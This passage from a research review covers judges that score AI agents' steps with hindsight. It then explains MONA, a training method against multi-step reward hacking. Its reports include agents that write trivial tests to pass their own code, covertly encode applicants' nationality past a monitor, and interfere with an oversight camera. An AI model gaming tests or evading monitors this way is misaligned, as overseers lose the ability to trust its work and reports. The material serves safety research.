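Another test revealed each run to JEV gradually and measured how far its ranking of the actions moved from its prefix ranking. On average, an action moved 1.95 places once JEV had the immediate result and 3.30 places once it had the whole run. Later information therefore changes the judgements a good deal, but this test does not show that it improves them. The strongest evidence for an improvement comes from training.

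### Training on the four kinds of score

The researchers used JEV's scores to train a small agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the final results. GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. The researchers adjusted that credit for each action:

credit = credit from the final result + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score in the group)

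A group here is eight runs of the same task. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the final results provide almost no signal, so the agent learns mainly from JEV.

The mug run shows the size of these adjustments, if we assume the other seven runs had the same average score. With the prefix view, the agent would gain 0.14 in credit for putting the cold mug away and lose 0.15 for opening the microwave. With hindsight, it would lose 0.01 for putting the mug away and gain 0.07 for opening the microwave. It would also lose 0.06 for going to the microwave, even though the chore requires it.

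The table gives the trained agents' success rates.

| Training scores | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final results only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix, Value | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, Progress | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, Value | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, Progress | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Whether hindsight helps depends on the question. It raises scores by nearly 5 points in both environments with the Progress question, but with the Value question it lowers scores by almost 10 points in ALFWorld and makes little difference in WebShop. With only the prefix, the two questions work about equally well.

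The best combination helped most on chores with a fixed order, where the agent completed 86.8%, compared with 70.6% to 79.9% for the other three combinations. JEV itself had completed only 14.7% of these chores, so a model that chooses actions badly can still produce scores that are useful for training. The agent also finished sooner, completing half of the shopping tasks within five actions. The same combination improved a 7-billion-parameter agent from 77.6% to 83.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.6% in WebShop. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run.

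The comparison with using final results alone is less reliable than the comparison between the four combinations, because the researchers took the GRPO figures from another paper. In WebShop, even the result for the Value question with hindsight is 11.5 points above those figures, although its scores should add little information beyond the final result. Either the scores contain more information in WebShop than in ALFWorld, or the two papers' training setups differ in a way that affects the results.

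The lead over the best prefix combination is also modest, about five of the 140 test chores in ALFWorld. The researchers ran each trained agent three times, which measures variation in its behaviour but not between training runs. They used only JEV as a teacher, and runs lasted at most 30 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Hindsight scores are unavailable until a run ends, so they cannot help a judge that must approve an action before the agent takes it.

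### What a judge sees and what it is asked

The effects of a judge's evidence and instructions are easier to separate when the faults are known in advance. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter judge either the request and reply alone or every step as well, and instructed it either to judge the reply or to check each step.

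Mohammadi measured how much more often the judge flagged the faulty runs than the correct runs they came from. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the results were:

| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect these faults, but it detected all of them only when told to check the steps. When told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

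Without the subtraction, a judge that saw only the reply would have seemed partly successful in an earlier round. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. The household study has no such control for its rise from 0.41 to 0.59, because the researchers did not score useless actions in the same situations under both views.

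Mohammadi's judges always assessed finished runs, so the experiment compares judgments of the whole run with judgments of its final reply, not of a prefix. It also used one simulated workplace and artificial faults, and its crossed comparison used one small model. Checking the steps did not make the judge reliable on the reply. It caught one invented promise every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

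Another complication is that a judge with hindsight usually sees the result as well as the steps. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using 1,255 runs by agents that write tests for software bugs. A 32-billion-parameter judge read each run and rated the quality of the work. It rated a useful test above a useless one 72.8% of the time, and 83.1% of the time when it was also told what had happened when the test ran on the faulty program. Showing the judge the correct fix made no clear difference, and neither did hiding the tools' outputs.

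A judge can therefore seem more perceptive just because it knows the result. The household researchers removed the success labels but left in ALFWorld's last observation, and a judge that reads about a heated mug going into the cabinet can work out that the chore is done. But knowing the result probably doesn't explain the training gain, because the Value question with hindsight gave the judge the same information and led to worse training results.

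### Revealing only the immediate consequence

In the mug run, the immediate result made JEV's judgement of the early placement worse. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless improved training with a method, TRIAL, that reveals nothing more than this. TRIAL asks no question about whether the action was good:

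1. The agent finishes a run.
2. For each turn, TRIAL adds the immediate result to the agent's prompt, such as the web page it reached or the new state of the room.
3. TRIAL recalculates how probable the agent's original response would have been with that result in view.
4. Training makes the parts of the response that became more probable more likely in future, and the parts that became less probable less likely.

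Turns with larger changes in probability receive more weight. If the average changes in three equally long turns are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

Zheng and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter agent to compare TRIAL with ordinary GRPO, a version that weighted every turn equally, and one that shuffled the weights between turns.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
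|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.4% | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| Equal weights | 62.8% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Shuffled weights | 56.8% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| TRIAL | 75.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

The agent learned best when each turn kept its own weight, though the figures come from one training run per method. In a sample of 21 successful runs, the largest weights went to picking up objects rather than to the final moves. Zheng and colleagues state that the weights do not measure a turn's causal importance to the final reward.

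TRIAL's success doesn't contradict the mug scores, because TRIAL uses the immediate result differently from JEV and combines it with GRPO, which still gives every action credit for the final result. The experiment shows that a training signal can be useful without the rest of the run. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version of TRIAL that revealed the rest of the run, so it is unknown whether that would have helped more.

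### Crediting many steps or blaming one

He and colleagues treat the same extra information as a source of bias, because their judge of coding runs chose a much later step when it could see the whole run. Part of the disagreement arises because their judge had to pick one step from each run, while JEV scored every action and could give several of them high scores.

Blaming a failure on one step usually means imagining that step corrected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, provided the later actions are corrected too. This definition assumes that the later actions are much better than those in the recorded run. It also allows only one right answer, so a judge that picks a step two places too late is wrong, whereas a judge that credits useful steps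 can misjudge several and still rank most of the others correctly.

One training method can use both approaches. TrajEvolve credits every necessary step of a successful ALFWorld run, but in a failed run it looks for the first mistake, because removing steps from a failure cannot show which ones success required. *My FAULT* (2026) focuses on failures and penalises only the steps cited in verified diagnoses.

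A bias towards later steps also does less harm in training than in a search for the decisive step. Suppose hindsight adds 0.3 to the score of every late action. A late action that deserves 0.5 then gets 0.8 and outscores an early one that deserves 0.7, so a judge that has to choose one picks the wrong step. Training depends on how the actions available at the same point compare. If two late actions deserve 0.5 and 0.2, they get 0.8 and 0.5, and the gap is still 0.3. As with process advantage verifiers, adding the same number to the score of every action in a situation does not change the average update.

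He and colleagues accept that signals based on future information suit training, even though these signals don't measure what one step caused in one run. The two findings are therefore compatible if hindsight mainly favours late steps, whichever action the agent took.

### Where the findings still conflict

Collider bias does not cancel in this way and can reverse the ranking of two actions available at the same point. For example, among runs that later needed backtracking, a good search can look worse than a poor one. Training on such scores would teach the agent to prefer the worse action, and more data would not correct this. The household study shows that hindsight helped on balance, but it may still have reversed some comparisons of this kind.

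The studies also disagree about what counts as a good judgement. He and colleagues found that their judge preferred steps that opened or revealed a correct file, and they take this as a sign that it was measuring relevance instead of effect. In the household study, a judge does well if it gives high scores to actions that achieve part of the goal, which is close to what He and colleagues criticise. If an agent picks up the right mug in every run, that action has an advantage of zero, yet JEV scored picking up the mug at 0.85.

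Outside household chores and shopping, hindsight has no consistent benefit. In *DENSE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written feedback on a first attempt at difficult command-line tasks and let them try again. One kind of feedback came from a judge that read the whole run at once, and the other from a judge that assessed each action without seeing its result or anything later.

| Agent | First attempt | Retry after whole-run feedback | Retry after prefix feedback |
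|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Whole-run feedback did better for two agents, prefix feedback did better for one, and the two tied for the fourth. The judges also differed in that one assessed all the actions in a single call and the other made a separate call for each.

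Zhang and colleagues found that, in failed runs by teams of agents, a judge that read the whole log at once was better at naming the agent responsible, while one that read step by step was better at finding the decisive error. Even so, their best overall method found the right step only 14.2% of the time. Reading step by step also gives the judge less text to handle at once, so its advantage in finding the error may not come from the lack of hindsight.

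The household study checked JEV's hindsight scores only against subgoals and training results. Its agent may therefore have improved by learning which actions are relevant to a chore, even where JEV was wrong about their effects. Replaying the ALFWorld runs could show whether the scores reflect what the actions cause.

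## MONA: rewarding steps on a forecast alone

In the household study, a judge produced better training scores when it could read the rest of the run. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose withholding that information when training future agents whose plans people may be unable to follow. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", scores each step on its immediate reward and on an overseer's forecast of where it will lead. Later events don't change the score.

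In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. A single action is sometimes enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user. MONA addresses only *multi-step* reward hacking, which requires at least two actions. For example, an agent might first make its work harder to check and then hand in bad work.

### Two objectives compared

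In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a)

In both objectives, the first term is the reward that the step itself earns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second term is the discounted reward that the agent later collects, estimated during training from its runs. In MONA, the second term is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. MONA's objective has no discount factor γ because it contains no later rewards.

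Developers can split each run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but each step has to earn approval when the agent takes it.

TAMER, a method for training robots from human feedback, also relied on the trainer to judge an action's later consequences, but MONA does this for safety.

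Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of an optimal continuation. If the approval equals the value of an expert's continuation, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, though a real overseer's estimates guarantee neither result.

Earlier steps must not be credited with later approvals either. Each approval is a forecast of later success, so an agent that added them up could collect reward by staying close to success without reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out. In its example, an agent must cross a stepping stone, losing 1 point, to reach a valuable goal, and then wait a long time before it can try again.

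Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the cycle earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the scores wrongly give the stepping stone 5 points for being near the goal. The cycle then scores about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone scores 5 per step. An agent that maximises the total stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares 5 points for staying with 100 for moving on, so it moves.

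### When ignorance is a safeguard

Ordinary training reinforces any plan that scores well, whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the scoring. Under MONA, a step earns no extra approval if the overseer does not understand its purpose, so training does not push the agent towards it, even if the overseer notices nothing wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a diagram of what influences what. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

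The proof covers only what training rewards. A trained agent could still take a series of steps that each look good to the overseer but together amount to a reward hack, and it could acquire aims that its training never rewarded.

### An overseer who trusts the agent too much

The coding agent from the earlier example can restructure the faulty code or patch it. Suppose it has a third option, simplifying the tests that will decide its final reward. If it does, it passes the tests 99% of the time but fixes the bug only 5% of the time. The overseer sees simplifying the tests as harmless tidying that won't help much, and forecasts a 50% chance of success.

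The overseer also believes that the agent follows up a restructuring carefully 80% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The forecast for restructuring is therefore

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

| First step | Overseer's forecast | Tests pass | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure | 0.78 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Simplify the tests | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the first step that most often leads to passing tests, so the agent learns to simplify the tests. MONA favours the step with the overseer's highest forecast, so the agent learns to restructure the code. The agent then fixes the bug 35.5% of the time instead of 5%, but always patching would have fixed it 60% of the time. MONA doesn't use test results to reward the first step, so passing simplified tests earns that step no reward, but the results also can't correct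 the overseer's mistaken forecast.

These figures assume that the follow-up stays the same. If training can improve it, MONA will, because the follow-up's immediate reward is the test result. Once the agent is always careful, restructuring succeeds 95% of the time, so the overseer's optimism has led to a better result. An overseer who correctly estimated the rate at 30% and never revised that estimate would have kept the agent patching, which succeeds 60% of the time.

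The overseer could study past runs to learn how the agent behaves. But if those records contain only test results, simplifying the tests will nearly always appear to work. Marklund and Van Roy's method for comparing fragments tries to separate a rater's false beliefs about what comes next from the rater's goals, whereas MONA trains directly on the forecast, including any false beliefs in it.

### Three tests of MONA

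Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks. Both methods used the same scoring for each step and differed only in whether the second step's score could influence training on the first step.

In the coding task, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers used 1,149 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement.

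Ordinary training led to higher scores on the agent's own tests but worse results on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent was writing trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

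Across five training runs, MONA reached roughly that ceiling while ordinary training exceeded it, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply but MONA's did not, so the ordinary agent must have been covertly passing on nationality in its summaries.

These two experiments are good evidence that blocking later rewards removes the incentive for multi-step hacking. They are weaker evidence that a forecast can replace those rewards, because neither experiment used one. The test checker assessed the tests as written, and the monitor looked for one forbidden topic. In the loan task, the monitor's penalties were close to zero, so MONA had little reason to change the summaries. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the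 results were similar.

The third setting tests foresight more directly. On a 4-by-4 grid, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole in view of a camera, but it can get more reward by interfering with the camera and pushing in both. The researchers took the approval from the exact values of a policy that does the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. They also varied the *horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards count.

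With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended, while longer horizons made interference more likely. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without interference. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

In a version that used a neural network, the ordinary agent ended up interfering 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA interfered 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, according to the released data examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). MONA also retrained an agent that began by interfering every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the strategy.

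Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive fourth experiment. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in a series of auctions, but the bidders never settled on collusion under either method.

### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer's forecast still has to assume some continuation. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

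| Source of the approval | Who continues | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task | Overseer | Forecast |
| The overseer imagines the agent finishing it | Agent | Forecast |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Either | Someone else's forecast |
| The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulator | Overseer | Observed result |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Agent | Simulated result |
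| The agent finishes the real task | Agent | Real result |

The first option restricts the agent to steps the overseer could use, so MONA suggests the second will often be the right choice. Prediction markets are risky because traders can predict a high reward without considering whether the agent earned it honestly. The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the loan task, the researchers tested approval based on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions came to depend on it. Reward hacking returned, even though the agent's own later rewards were still not used to train the first step.

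Math-Shepherd's rollouts and the provers in process advantage verifiers score steps in much the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA rules out. The loan result does not contradict the gains those methods made in mathematics. A rollout label inherits any flaw in the final score, and a score based on a known correct answer has fewer flaws to exploit than one based on biased loan decisions.

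Heath extended the grid experiment by training simple classifiers to supply the approval. In the best run, the agent never interfered with the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The approval was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking, so the classifiers had to learn what hacking looks like. MONA's overseer is not supposed to need that knowledge.

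### What the safeguard costs

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. An agent trained on those experts' approval would probably not have learned to play it. In Go, that would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues accept such losses where nobody can trust the measure of success. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm.

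Developers can recover some performance by letting a few later rewards count, but performance does not always change smoothly as more rewards are included. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Developers also have to choose how much the agent does in a single step. Larger steps require fewer forecasts but leave more room for hacking within each step.

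In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (a post retitled in 2025), Byrnes expects the method to greatly limit what agents can do, possibly so much that a powerful agent trained this way could do nothing significant. He agrees that it solves a narrower problem, because training would no longer reinforce harmful actions that nobody had noticed. His estimate assumes future systems that learn much as human brains do, and he says it may not apply to language models.

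Readers raised more practical objections to a companion post, also called *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. One asked whether the agent would learn to impress its judges instead of completing tasks. Shah replied that an overseer might approve a wrong click as the agent booked a restaurant, but would then see the mistake in the history and approve going back. He would also show the overseer each action's immediate result. That should prevent simple errors, though in the household study, seeing the immediate result made the judge more confident that putting a cold mug away was progress.

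Another reader asked why the overseer should not just choose the actions itself. The researchers replied that the agents' true performance had risen during training, so they had become better than the model they started from. This is only partial evidence that the overseer's approval helped, because the agents also learned from test results and correct loan decisions. Readers also wanted to see MONA on ordinary tasks that were not designed to elicit bad behavior. The team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to make even ordinary multi-step training work, and most of them had since moved on to other projects.

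In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), Byrnes adds that an agent trained only on short-term rewards might still develop long-term aims. Shah agreed in the comments, but thought this showed only that scheming might happen, not that it is inevitable. He also pointed out that even ordinary training rewards actions only for their results within a limited period, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that in future systems that learn as brains do, this period need not limit how far ahead an agent plans, citing his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks take a long time and are hard to divide into short pieces. If that is right, an overseer would have to forecast the value of each step over the same period.
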